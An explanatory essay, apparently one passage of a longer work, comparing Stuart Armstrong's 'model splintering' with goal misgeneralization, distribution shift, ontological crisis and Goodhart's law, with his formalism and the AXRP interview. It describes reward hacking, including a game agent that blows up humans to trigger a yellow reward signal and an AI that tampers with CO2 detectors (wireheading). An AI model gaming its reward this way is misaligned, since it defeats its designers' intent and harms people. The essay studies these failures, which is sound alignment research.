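# Model splintering compared with goal misgeneralization, distribution shift and ontological crisis

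## The four ideas and the claim that they are one

Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts from one model of the world when a person or machine moves to another. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, illustrate it with death. Doctors before the twentieth century could define death as the stopping of the heart, because everything else that matters about death (permanent unresponsiveness, a decaying brain) accompanied it. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could recover. A police AI that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

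Model splintering is a term from AI alignment, the field that tries to get artificial intelligence to act on the goals people intend. Three other ideas in and around that field, distribution shift, ontological crisis and goal misgeneralization, describe similar problems. Stuart Armstrong, who introduced "model splintering" in 2020, has argued that these are largely one problem, and that it is also described by Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics that measures fail once people aim at them. If Armstrong is right, a method that fixes one of the failures has a fair chance of fixing the rest, and research should focus on their common cause. But if the failures merely resemble each other, a common name will lead people to expect shared fixes that don't exist.

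### A child who has met only brown dogs

Suppose parents cheer whenever their young daughter points at a dog and stay quiet when she points at anything else. Every dog on their street happens to be brown.

The child is an agent, meaning any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. A program that plays a video game is also an agent. The child's policy is the rule that determines what she does based on what she sees, whether or not she could put it into words. The cheering acts as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. Here, pointing at a dog gets 1 and everything else gets 0. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

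A feature is a property that a model uses to describe situations, such as being brown, four-legged, furry or barking. The child's model also includes expectations about which features go together, and on her street brown fur and barking always do. Training is the period when she gets the cheers. Deployment is whatever comes afterwards, such as a week on a farm with a white poodle and a brown calf, where nobody cheers.

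The intended goal, R, is to point at dogs, but she might instead have learned a proxy goal, R', which is to point at brown four-legged animals. R and R' lead to the same behaviour on the street, so no amount of cheering there could distinguish them. Her parents made no mistakes in cheering, and there was no calf on the street for her to point at. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification: the training data fit several solutions that behave differently on new data.

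Machine learning models have this problem too. Franklin and colleagues mention an image classifier that seemed good at detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but had learned to spot chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. A drain was as good a sign as the lung itself while the two appeared together, but it is useless for detecting the condition in undiagnosed patients, who have not yet been given one.

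### Where the terms come from

The trip to the farm is a distribution shift, a difference between the probabilities of situations in training and in deployment. White dogs and brown calves were absent from the street but are common on the farm. The idea comes from statistics and machine learning rather than from alignment, and a book about it, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, had appeared by 2009. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) point out in *CoinRun* that such a shift can worsen a learning algorithm's performance. It need not do so. A child who had properly learned what a dog is would undergo the same shift when she met the same poodle and calf, but she would point at the poodle.

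An ontological crisis can occur without any change in the agent's surroundings. The term comes from de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of states and things that its model of the world contains, and designers may write the agent's goal in those terms. If the agent then replaces its ontology with a better one, the goal may have no definite meaning in the new terms, and the agent cannot plan until that meaning is settled. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, atoms are no longer clear-cut objects, and the new ontology may not contain them at all, even though the region itself has not changed. The girl would face a similar problem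 if, years later, a biology course replaced her category "dog" with lineages that interbreed with wolves. She would have to work out what now counts as pointing at a dog, even though she had not met any new animals.

Armstrong's term, model splintering, covers both kinds of change. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (episode 18), he described it as what happens when the features or concepts "on which you built your goals or your reward functions break down". Franklin and colleagues explain that this can happen because human concepts, outside mathematics, refer to collections of correlated features. On the child's street, "dog" refers to something brown, furry, four-legged and barking, but on the farm those features no longer all occur together. Armstrong describes a continuum from a car with a new coat of paint, which is plainly still a car, to a change of ontology,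 where it can be quite unclear what the old name should apply to. Reward splintering occurs when the breakdown leaves a reward function without one clear natural successor. Armstrong calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept past the breakdown while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

Goal misgeneralization concerns what the learner then does. On the farm the girl walks past the poodle, finds the calf and confidently points at it. She still has her skills, but she has learned the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations, including an agent that learned to run right instead of fetching a coin. An earlier version of their paper used the term "objective robustness failure"; they took the present name from Shah, Varma and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization*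 (2022). Shah and colleagues stress that the failure can occur even when the learner got correct feedback throughout training, which distinguishes it from failures caused by a faulty reward function. Both groups also distinguish it from incompetence. If the girl had burst into tears at the farm gate and pointed at nothing, she would have generalized badly, but she would not have been competently pursuing the wrong goal.

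Goodhart's law is older than any of these three terms. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that any pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization destroys the statistical link between a goal and the proxy used for it. Suppose the girl's parents want to encourage her interest in animals, so they start giving her a raisin each time she points at one. Until then, how often she pointed was a decent sign of how much she was noticing. Within a day she is circling the neighbour's dog and pointing at it forty times. She has met no new animal and her ideas about dogs haven't changed, but her pointing is no longer a good sign of what she notices, because she now does it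 to get raisins. ("Proxy" also has a slightly different sense here, since the parents chose to count points, whereas the girl acquired R' without anyone choosing it.) In *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Garrabrant wrote that Goodhart's law "is not a single phenomenon" and counted at least four mechanisms behind it.

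### The claim

According to Armstrong, goal misgeneralization happens when the concepts an AI relies on start to splinter. He considers this splintering a form of ontological crisis and an example of the Goodhart problem. In his view, many alignment problems merge at this level.

A small game that Armstrong built for *Value generalisation value correction* (2026) shows why the claim is attractive. Humans enter the screen from the left, and the player saves them by drilling through obstacles so that they can walk off to the right. A yellow bar at the top grows each time one gets out. A learning agent had to work out what earns reward from recordings of good play, and it mostly settled on the growth of the yellow bar. The player can also make a human explode, which is almost never a good move, and a large yellow frowning face then appears across the score bar as a reproach. The agent's learned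 reward responded far more strongly to the yellow of the face than to a rescue, so the agent learned to blow up the humans one after another. Armstrong calls this a classical failure of goal misgeneralization, "or reward hacking, or a failure of symbol grounding, or Goodhart failure". (Reward hacking is scoring well by unintended means; symbol grounding is keeping a symbol attached to the thing it stands for.) He adds that most of these failure modes are "tightly related".

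That is much weaker than saying they are the same, and the claim varies in both strength and direction from one statement to the next. Armstrong's "happens when" presents splintering as a cause of goal misgeneralization, or at least as something that always accompanies it. His "a form of" and "an example of" place splintering inside two larger classes, ontological crises and Goodhart problems. In the AXRP interview, splintering is the larger class, and changes of ontology are its extreme end. Descriptions of how splintering relates to distribution shift also differ. Armstrong and colleagues write that splintering between training and test environments results in a distribution shift, while Franklin and colleagues, who include Armstrong, treat splintering as a variation of the trouble that algorithms have once the distribution has shifted.

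The latest version, *Value generalisation theory of change* (Armstrong, 2026), changes the vocabulary again. It defines model splintering as the move to a new model in which old goals may no longer be well defined, and "value generalisation" as the skill of extending those goals sensibly. It treats most alignment failures as failures of that skill. An ontological crisis is a traditional example of such a failure, and a Goodhart problem is a failure to extend a proxy from the environment where it was first defined to a new one where it has become a target. Armstrong wants to build on this idea, and the sequel, *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice*, lists investment or grants, a small research team and computing resources as the inputs.

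From the start, he has recognized the risk of applying splintering too broadly. In 2020 he wrote that he could connect almost every recent post he had read on AI safety to splintering, but he acknowledged that this was not necessarily a good sign, because an idea offered as the solution to every problem doesn't solve any of them.

### Three tests for a unifying idea

Medicine offers an example of a unification that worked. Physicians long treated consumption, a wasting disease of the lungs, and scrofula, a swelling of the glands in the neck, as different diseases. After Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, they learned that both were usually tuberculosis. Doctors lost nothing by the change, since they could still say which part of the body was infected. They could also distinguish patients whom the old terms had grouped together, because some people who coughed and wasted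 away had tumours and no bacterium. When antibiotics against tuberculosis arrived in the 1940s, they helped with both conditions. By contrast, "fever" groups malaria with influenza by a shared symptom, and a drug that clears malaria does not treat influenza.

The same questions apply to splintering. It passes the translation test if we can restate each older idea in terms of splintering without losing a distinction that the older idea drew. The restatement would have to preserve several distinctions. Langosco and colleagues separate an agent with the wrong goal from an agent that has lost its skills. Shah and colleagues separate failures after correct feedback from failures that a faulty reward function produced. De Blanc's crisis can occur in an agent whose surroundings have not changed, and Manheim and Garrabrant reserve "Goodhart effect" for a collapse that optimization causes. Describing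 all these cases in terms of splintering is not enough, because a broad enough formalism can describe nearly anything. Armstrong told Filan that his own formalism can express any change of ontology, and that he did not know whether it was useful except as a thinking tool.

To pass the separation test, the idea of splintering has to help someone distinguish cases that the older ideas confuse. Trips to two farms might be equally large distribution shifts, but what counts as a dog might remain perfectly clear on one farm and not on the other. Splintering adds something to the idea of distribution shift if someone can use it to sort such pairs before seeing how the agent behaves. If they can sort them only afterwards, splintering is a way of describing results.

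Another test is whether a remedy for one of the failures works for the others. Filan asked Armstrong whether work on a set of happy and sad faces would teach anyone much about extending the concept of legal equality, and whether each new application would need new ideas. Armstrong replied that this was a practical question rather than a theoretical one, and that if he already knew the answer he would have a decent theory of how to proceed. A shared remedy isn't enough to show that two failures are the same, since switching the machine off stops both a misgeneralizing agent and an agent in an ontological crisis. Better evidence would be a method that acts on the splintered concept itself, for instance by generating both R and R' as candidate goals and then choosing between them. The method would also have to work against a Goodhart failure or an ontological crisis as well as in a game with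 a coin.

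## What model splintering means

Whether splintering can pass those tests depends on what counts as splintering. Armstrong defined the term fairly exactly in 2020. He defined a model and an improvement on a model, then described what happens to a reward function when an AI moves from the old model to the improved one.

Armstrong wanted a definition for moves between imperfect models. Much theoretical work on AI instead describes a perfect reasoner and how closely a real machine could approximate it. AIXI, the best-known such reasoner, assigns a probability to every computer program that might be producing its observations and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. If AIXI learned quantum mechanics after years of classical physics, it would raise the probability of some programs and lower that of others, as it does after any other observation. Nothing in the algorithm would mark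 the moment when AIXI's old concepts stopped applying, which is what Armstrong cares about.

### Features, environments and probabilities

Armstrong writes a model as M = (F, E, Q). F is the set of features, each with a name and a range of possible values. E is the set of environments where the model is valid. Q is a probability distribution that links the features, so someone who knows a few of them can predict others.

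His running example comes from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles rubes, which are red smooth cubes, and bleggs, which are blue furred eggs. Suppose the factory's sorting AI starts with only two features, colour (red or blue) and texture (smooth or furred). These have four values in total, and the formalism treats each of the 16 subsets of those values as a conceivable description of an object. Most of these descriptions, such as a thing that is both red and blue or a thing with no texture, make no sense. Armstrong allows them because other features can have several values at once or none. White light, for example, has many frequencies and no height. E cuts the 16 down to two, red-smooth and blue-furred, because the factory has never contained anything else. Q then gives a red object probability 1 of being smooth.

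E is there because a good model can be badly wrong outside its range. The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. For one mole of gas (a standard quantity) at 0 °C in a 22.4-litre container, the law predicts a pressure of one atmosphere. The more elaborate van der Waals equation agrees to within one per cent for both nitrogen and carbon dioxide. In a one-litre container at the same temperature, the ideal law predicts 22.4 atmospheres for both gases, while the van der Waals equation gives about 22.0 for nitrogen and 19.8 for carbon dioxide. Armstrong's ideal-gas model therefore has only ordinary temperatures and pressures in its E.

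### Moving to a better model

A refinement of M is a new model, M∗ = (F∗, E∗, Q∗), that covers everything M covered and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Comparing the two requires a way to match new environments with old ones, and Armstrong uses a map, q. It takes each environment in E∗₀, a part of E∗, to an environment in E, and it leaves no environment in E without a counterpart. (De Blanc's treatment of ontological crises also relies on maps between an old ontology and a new one.)

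In the gas example, q discards the van der Waals model's extra feature, the volume that a mole of the molecules themselves takes up. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen differ in this feature, so they are different environments in E∗₀, but q maps both to "a litre of gas" in E. M∗ is a refinement if its predictions, translated through q into the old terms, are at least as good as those of Q.

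Very different changes count as refinements. A physicist who predicts how a light ray bends in water from the sine of its angle, instead of the angle itself, keeps the same features and environments but gets a better Q. Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics brings in new features. An AI that leaves its training environment for a more varied one may keep all its features and have a larger E. Since a distribution shift and a scientific revolution can both be refinements under this definition, Armstrong can speak of a continuum between them.

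Now let R be a reward function on the old model. (In this formalism R is the reward as somebody wrote it in terms of the old features, whether or not it captures everything the designer intended.) A refactoring of R is a reward function R∗ on the new model that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀.

Suppose R counts red objects, and the training set has 100 rubes and 100 bleggs, so R is 100. The AI then refines its model by adding two features, shape and whether the object glows in the dark (bleggs glow and rubes stay dark). "Count red" is a refactoring of R. "Count smooth", "count cubes" and "count dark" are refactorings too, because they also give 100 on the training objects. Any weighted sum of the four counts is also a refactoring if the weights add up to 1. Armstrong gives the perverse example of cubes, plus half the smooth objects, plus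 half the dark objects, minus the red objects. On the training set this is 100 + 50 + 50 − 100 = 100, even though it subtracts a point for each red object.

The perverse version can still give correct results in many cases. If the AI sees only that an object is red, it can infer from Q that the object is almost certainly also a smooth, dark cube. The score is then 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, and the AI correctly treats the object as a rube.

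Then ten cubes arrive that are red, furred and dark. "Count red" now gives 110, "count smooth" gives 100, and the perverse sum gives 110 + 50 + 55 − 110 = 105. The equation for refactorings doesn't determine which is right, because it applies only on E∗₀, and no old environment contained anything red and furred. The link between redness and smoothness has also weakened: among the objects now in the factory, the probability that a red one is smooth has dropped from 1 to 100/110, or about 0.91. The choice affects behaviour, since an AI that maximises "count smooth" has a reason to shave the ten cubes, while one that maximises "count red" can leave the fur alone but might start painting bleggs.

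### When a reward splinters

Armstrong considers only natural refactorings, because any reward would splinter at the first new object if every refactoring counted equally. R∗ is a natural refactoring of R if it approximately equals R(q(e∗)) on E∗₀, if it has a simple definition in terms of the new features and R, and if the new features themselves have simple definitions. The move to M∗ splinters R if R has no natural refactoring on M∗, or has two or more that differ appreciably. The ten furred cubes splinter the reward for rubes, because "count red" and "count smooth" are equally simple but give different rewards.

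The history of science has examples of each outcome, and Armstrong gave Filan several of them in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The concept of energy has a clear, though not identical, successor in relativity. Temperature has two direct successors, the quantity physicists use and the neuroscientific account of why a day feels hot. Armstrong thinks the air and fire of ancient Greek physics have no real extrapolation. Filan was not convinced by this last example, since he still talks about air and fire and would mostly agree with an ancient Greek about which things are air and which are fire. His objection shows how much depends on E, since the Greek concepts work well enough in a kitchen but fail in a theory of why things rise and fall.

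Armstrong then defines splintering for features and models in terms of rewards. A new model splinters a feature if it splinters a reward that is 1 when the feature takes a certain value and 0 otherwise. A model splinters when at least one of its features does. For example, Newtonian mechanics splinters in the move to special relativity because the feature "total rest mass" splinters.

New features do not necessarily splinter a reward. Suppose a better camera shows the AI that some rubes are reddish purple and some bleggs are bluish purple. The model now has four colours, and "count red" must become "count red and reddish purple". But every smooth, dark cube is still either red or reddish purple, and every blegg is still either blue or bluish purple, so all the refactorings agree on every object in the factory. If a shipment of purplish rubes then arrives, the AI faces a distribution shift,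 but its reward has not splintered.

*Reward splintering for AI design*, a later post, describes an AI that talks to customers, who afterwards click either "happy" or "disappointed". The designers give the AI a reward of 1 for each "happy". If the AI learns to detect whether customers arrive in a good mood, it can predict the clicks better, but this gives no reason to doubt that the reward is for clicks. Next it learns to detect smiles and finds, in its old data, that customers smiled in almost exactly the cases that earned a reward. The rewarded feature has now splintered, because the reward might be for clicks, smiles, or some mixture. The reward itself has not yet splintered, because whatever produces smiles also produces clicks. It splinters once the AI has met customers who smile and leave without filling in the survey, and bored ones who click "happy" at random.

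Conversely, the middle stage of that story shows splintering without distribution shift. The AI has the same data about the same customers, plus one new feature, and that feature is enough to split the thing it was rewarded for.

### Why the order of learning matters

Suppose a human labels red cubes 1 and blue eggs 0, and the AI can see only colour, so its reward is "count red". Eventually it will also see shape and encounter objects whose colour and shape vary independently.

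The agent might reach a world with red eggs and blue cubes in two steps. First it leaves the training room while it can still see only colour, so the one simple way to extend its reward is to count red things. Later it learns to see shape and discovers that some of the objects around it are red eggs and blue cubes. By then its reward already covers these objects, and it is plainly a reward for colour. There was one natural refactoring at each step, so nothing splintered.

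The reward splinters when the training model is compared directly with the final model. Every red thing in training was also a cube, so the human's labels fit "count cubes" as well as "count red". If the wider world holds 48 red cubes, 32 red eggs, 12 blue cubes and 8 blue eggs, "count cubes" gives a reward of 60 and "count red" gives 80, and neither rule is simpler than the other.

A relation such as "taller than" is transitive because if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Refactoring is also transitive, but natural refactoring isn't. The AI that went in two steps had no more evidence about what the human wanted than the AI that made the comparison directly. It became sure about colour only because it happened to be blind to shape when it left the room. Armstrong concludes that an AI whose reward comes from a training environment should check for splintering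 directly against its model of that environment, not against the version of the reward it adopted most recently.

To follow this advice, the AI has to keep its training data, or a good enough model of it, and go back to it each time it acquires a new feature. It can then catch problems that nobody foresaw. In Yudkowsky's story, rubes contain palladium and bleggs contain vanadium. Suppose neither the human nor the AI knew this during training, and the AI finds out later. It can work out that every rube in the training set must have contained palladium. If the factory now receives many rubes containing vanadium, the AI can tell that they differ from the rubes it was trained on, even though metal content played no part in its training.

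This works even if the AI and the human share no features. Armstrong imagines one agent that sorts objects by two of the four features and another that sorts by the other two, and they agree about every object in training. If both later move to a fuller model with all the features, they will also agree about whether the reward has a natural refactoring there. A human can use the same comparison to check an interpretation of what an AI is doing. If we think an AI recognises pandas by the pattern of black and white hair, we can collect examples of that pattern, confirm that they match the AI's classifications in training, and have the AI alert us when the two no longer match.

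### The four terms of 2022

By 2022 Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman thought they had been using "model splintering" for several things, so they distinguished four concepts. Model splintering is still the breakdown of concepts between one world-model and another, and concept extrapolation is still the remedy for it. Value splintering, or reward splintering, occurs when model splintering makes a value function, reward function, goal or preference invalid. The remedy for this is value extrapolation, which applies concept extrapolation to a value, a preference or an agent's goal.

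One of Armstrong and Gorman's examples is an AI that gets more reward when detectors all over the Earth measure less carbon dioxide. If the AI tampers with the detectors or their signal, it gets the reward without changing the air, which researchers call wireheading. Armstrong and Gorman admit that this failure could be described in several ways. The concept "measured CO₂" could have broken down, or the concept could be fine and only its correlation with the reward has failed, or the reward signal may no longer match the reward. They say several descriptions are possible because most descriptive labels stand for bundles of correlated features.

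Compared with 2020, the definitions now run in the opposite direction. In 2020 Armstrong defined the splintering of rewards first and the splintering of models in terms of it. In 2022 model splintering comes first and value splintering is its consequence. The two versions can give different verdicts. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that is both a police officer and a social worker. In training it earned a reward for making people happy when there was no law to enforce, and for enforcing the law when nobody was filling in a survey. Then it has to arrest someone who would much rather it didn't. "Happy" and "law enforced" both mean what they always meant, and no correlation has failed, since in training the two never occurred together. Yet the reward has no clear extension. Under the 2020 definition this is reward splintering without any splintering of features, whereas under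 the 2022 wording it is hard to see what model splintering could have caused it. (*Reward splintering for AI design* avoids the problem by treating the reward as one more feature of the model, so that a broken reward is automatically a broken feature.)

The same post describes how learning more can repair a splintered reward. In the police case, the AI may later form the concept of its programmers' approval and see that they approved of both happy people and law enforcement. It then has a more general reward that can cover the arrest.

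Another change in wording matters more for comparing splintering with the other ideas. Franklin and colleagues' abstract describes model splintering as features or concepts shifting "as the world changes over time". That description covers heart transplants, because surgeons changed what happens to people whose hearts stop, but not the discovery of quantum mechanics, because the world was already quantum-mechanical. The 2020 definition and the 2022 wording, which refers to world-models, cover both cases. The 2020 definition is the right one for asking whether splintering includes ontological crises.

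None of these definitions mentions behaviour. An AI whose reward has splintered might notice, stop and ask a human what to do, in which case no goal misgeneralization occurs. The definitions also don't specify whose version of the reward has splintered. Armstrong separates cases where only the AI's version splinters from cases where the human's does too. If a robot is supposed to put one Lego block on top of another and merely flips over the block it should have stacked, any human can see the error, and more feedback will fix it. As a case where both versions splinter, Armstrong imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer has programmed to increase people's honour. The word has since split into many meanings, including reputation, chastity, integrity and vengeance. Asking people today which one they mean would not tell the AI what to do, because nobody already has the answer, so the AI would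 need some way of resolving the ambiguity. *Concept extrapolation key posts* mentions an even more extreme case, defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

### How simple is "simply"?

Armstrong said his definition was full of "caveats and weaselly terms". A natural refactoring must approximately match the old reward, and both the refactoring and the features must have simple definitions. He left open what counts as approximate or simple, and when a new model is "at least as good" as an old one.

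The example of the 100 rubes and 100 bleggs shows why he needed such terms. If one ordinary rube, identical to the others, is added, the reward "count red" gives 101, but the reward "count red objects, except for the new one" gives 100. The second reward agrees with the first on every training object, so it is a refactoring. Without the requirement of simplicity, a single extra rube would therefore splinter the reward, and so would leaving the training set running for a few more seconds.

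The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty for predictions in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so our evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. We can't choose between them by simplicity alone, because what counts as simple depends on the features we start with. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen", which is defined the same way with the colors swapped, would find those words simple and would have to define "green" with a clause about dates.

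That is presumably why Armstrong asks for simply defined features as well as a simply defined reward. He says that adding "temperature" to a model is very different from adding "divergence from standard temperatures". If every training object was at the standard temperature, the divergence was always zero, so "count red minus divergence" matches the old reward perfectly. This formula is very short if the model has the divergence feature, but needs an extra constant and a subtraction if it has only temperature. Requiring simple features helps, but Goodman's question then applies to the features, since someone still has to decide which ones are simple.

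Requiring simplicity can also rule out the right answer. A reader of Armstrong's post imagined the factory manager keeping one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave those two alone, so the correct reward is "sort everything except these", which has the form the definition is meant to exclude. A human would understand the exception at once, but only because humans know about visitors and display cases.

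*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* describes a related difficulty. A learner may be able to pick out all the dogs it has seen by their colour. Extending its concept of a dog gives us more dogs, but extending the rule it uses to identify them leads it to classify black rocks as dogs and white poodles as something else. The definition and the rule can each have their own natural extrapolation, so we need to know which one we are extrapolating, not just that a natural extrapolation exists.

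As for "approximately", Armstrong's original version of the example had a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and a single red furred cube. "Count red" and "count smooth" then differ by one part in a billion, and any sensible tolerance would treat them as the same reward. With ten furred cubes among 100 rubes they differ by a tenth. He suggested replacing the yes-or-no question with a measure of the degree of splintering, and *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes one. It gives each candidate reward r a score for how well it fits the original reward R:

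f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)).

Here d is how far r is from R on the labelled training data, and c is how complicated r is. A reward that matches the data and is easy to state gets a high score. Next, let m(r) be the most that the AI could expect to score on r if it did nothing but pursue r. The degree of splintering is

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term is what the AI could get if it could pursue each candidate separately. The second is the most it can get by pursuing a weighted mixture of all of them. The difference is never negative, and once it passes some threshold, the AI should conclude that its reward has splintered.

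Suppose the two candidates are "count red" and "count smooth", with a score of 0.5 each, and the AI runs a machine that makes 100 objects. If the machine can make red smooth objects, 100 of them earn 100 under both rewards. The first term is 50 + 50 = 100 and the second is also 100, so the difference is zero. But if the machine can make only red furred objects and blue smooth ones, every object counts towards one reward and not the other. The first term is still 100, but the mixture can reach only 50, so the difference is 50.

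This measure tracks something slightly different from the 2020 definition, which depends on whether the candidates assign different values to some environment, as they do whenever there are ten furred cubes in the building. The later measure depends on whether the AI has to do worse by one candidate in order to do better by another. That is more useful to an AI deciding whether to worry, but it makes splintering depend on what the AI can do. A new machine could splinter the reward, or repair it, without changing the meaning of "red". The measure also depends on c, so someone still has to choose the language in which to measure complexity, which is Goodman's problem again.

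Experiments may offer a partial solution. Armstrong described one to Filan in which an AI learns "zero" from images of a zero above a zero, and "one" from images of a one above a one. A human sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But any curve in either digit would distinguish the labels equally well, so the labelled data contain hundreds of features and hundreds of possible extrapolations. Unlabelled data can narrow these down. If the AI then sees many images with a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, the top digit and the bottom digit are the features that now vary separately. If it sees images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different features matter. On this view, nobody needs to list the natural features in advance, because the AI can learn from the situations it meets which features have separated, though not which one the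 human cared about.

Armstrong tried to treat his models as a category, a mathematical structure made up of objects and maps that can be chained together. Here the objects are the models, and the maps are ways of moving between them. *"Generalised" models*, the slides for a talk, requires that the probability of any set of environments in one model not exceed the probability of everything that corresponds to it in the other. This works for adding detail. If half the objects are rubes, then smooth rubes and furred rubes together must make up at least half. It fails when the AI learns that it was mistaken. If the AI decides that 60 per cent of the objects are rubes, bleggs drop from 50 per cent to 40, which breaks the condition. The slides list this among the formalism's weaknesses, although they also describe most model changes as a refinement followed by an improvement to Q.

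A category theorist concluded in *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* that a suitable class of maps probably exists but that nobody has identified it yet. The post also notes that Armstrong later dropped E and wrote models as just F and Q. Dropping E loses less than it might seem to, because Q can be left undefined wherever the model doesn't apply. The missing maps are a more serious problem, because theorems about when an extrapolation is safe would have to be about those maps. Armstrong has never relied heavily on category theory in this work. He wrote in a footnote to *Generalised models as a category* that he was "not fully sold" on it, but that it makes one think carefully.

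### Filan's blockchain

Filan put a version of the grue problem to Armstrong that is harder to dismiss. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, grows almost every day to a length that no AI has encountered before. For any concept, we can imagine applying it as usual once the chain is one block longer, or reversing it at that point. Does this mean that models are splintering all the time?

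Armstrong told Filan that model splintering happens constantly, and that although the space of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. He is trying to find some extrapolations of human values that people could live with, rather than every possible one.

Filan then asked how an AI would find those. Suppose all it knows is that he wants a high bank balance. It could extrapolate that he always will, or that he will want a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Armstrong often recommends that an AI facing several extrapolations be conservative and look for something that does reasonably well on all of them. But these two are exact opposites once the blockchain reaches that length, so no balance would then satisfy both.

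Armstrong replied that if Filan really wanted his balance to fall after a certain date, there should be some trace of it, such as a plan to cash out. Without such a trace, the AI should ignore the possibility, just as we ignore grue when we predict the colour of emeralds. He also suggested that strange extrapolations tend to cancel out. For every one in which we suddenly stop valuing human life, there is another in which we suddenly value it twice as much, and no reason to favour either.

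Extrapolations don't always cancel out. If X is the normal value, 0 and 2X average to X, but Filan's flip has the value −X, and averaging that with 2X gives only half of X. To cancel the flip, the AI would need to give equal weight to an extrapolation on which the value suddenly triples. Filan asked why the average of X and −X isn't simply zero, and Armstrong agreed that the AI needs some prior view about which extrapolations are likely. He said this view could come partly from complexity, though he did not want to rely on that. He put more trust in the fact that human values generally don't reverse for no reason, and in what people would say if asked whether they wanted theirs to. A programmer could also hand-code a rule against arbitrary reversals and test whether it helped.

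The comparison with emeralds is fair up to a point. Scientists make progress even though nobody has solved Goodman's problem, but someone who wrongly expects blue emeralds will find out when the next one is dug up. An AI that has wrongly extrapolated a reward gets no such correction unless a human labels the new situation, and Armstrong told Filan that asking humans is only a stopgap for current systems. The AI therefore depends more on its starting assumptions than a scientist does. Armstrong said on AXRP that those assumptions come from human judgement, through either people's stated preferences or the programmer's choices.

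His first answer to Filan also fits awkwardly with his own definition. He introduced natural refactorings so that one more rube, or a few more seconds, would not splinter a reward. If "flip when the chain reaches a certain length" isn't simple, then wanting a high balance has only one natural refactoring, and adding another block to the chain splinters nothing. Perhaps he meant that splintering is always present to some tiny degree, which would suit the later measure. But if splintering in this loose sense happens every day, it explains very little about a failure, because it also happens when nothing goes wrong. An informative explanation has to use the stricter sense and name at least two simple rewards that fit the training data but differ on the case at hand.

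## Distribution shift compared with splintering

To show that a distribution has shifted, we only have to compare how often situations occur in training and in deployment. We don't have to specify any reward, let alone two that conflict. But statisticians divide shifts into kinds, and one of them, concept shift, sounds a lot like splintering.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be what a system sees, such as a photograph or a patient's symptoms, and let y be the correct label, such as "cat" or "influenza". Training data come from a distribution P(x, y), and deployment data come from another distribution, P′(x, y). We can factor either of them in two ways:

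P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three kinds of shift by letting one factor change while the other stays fixed:

- Covariate shift: P′(x) ≠ P(x), but P′(y|x) = P(y|x).
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: P′(y) ≠ P(y), but P′(x|y) = P(x|y).
- Concept shift: P′(y|x) ≠ P(y|x), but P′(x) = P(x).

The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. Only the inputs have changed, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. In theory the best classifier stays the same, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes, but a learner can still do badly because its training data overrepresent the wrong inputs.

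Label shift is the natural assumption when y causes x, as diseases cause symptoms. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have influenza and 80 of them cough, as do 90 of the 900 others. Someone who coughs then has influenza with probability 80/170, or 47 per cent. In an epidemic with 500 cases, 400 of the sick and 50 of the others cough, and the probability rises to 89 per cent. P(y|x) has nearly doubled, although the effects and definition of influenza haven't changed. This is one reason to require P′(x) = P(x) in the definition of concept shift. Under that definition the epidemic isn't concept shift, because the share of people coughing rose from 17 to 45 per cent.

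The standard remedy for covariate shift is to give each training example the weight P′(x)/P(x). If the training set has 90 photographs and 10 cartoons, but half the deployment pictures will be cartoons, each photograph gets a weight of about 0.56 and each cartoon a weight of 5. The learner then behaves as if it had trained on equal amounts of both. Estimating the weights requires only unlabelled pictures from deployment. But Dive into Deep Learning warns that the method works only if every kind of deployment input could have appeared in training. If training had no cartoons, their weight would be infinite and there would be no examples to apply it to.

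Reweighting can't help with a splintered reward either. "Count red" and "count smooth" gave the same answer for every rube and blegg in the training set. Neither rule makes mistakes on those objects, so both fit the data equally well whatever weights we use.

### Why concept shift is not splintering

Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks. Dive into Deep Learning uses this as an example of concept shift, along with diagnostic criteria for mental illness and job titles. If we move a system that names drinks to another region, P(y|x) changes, even if the cans look the same.

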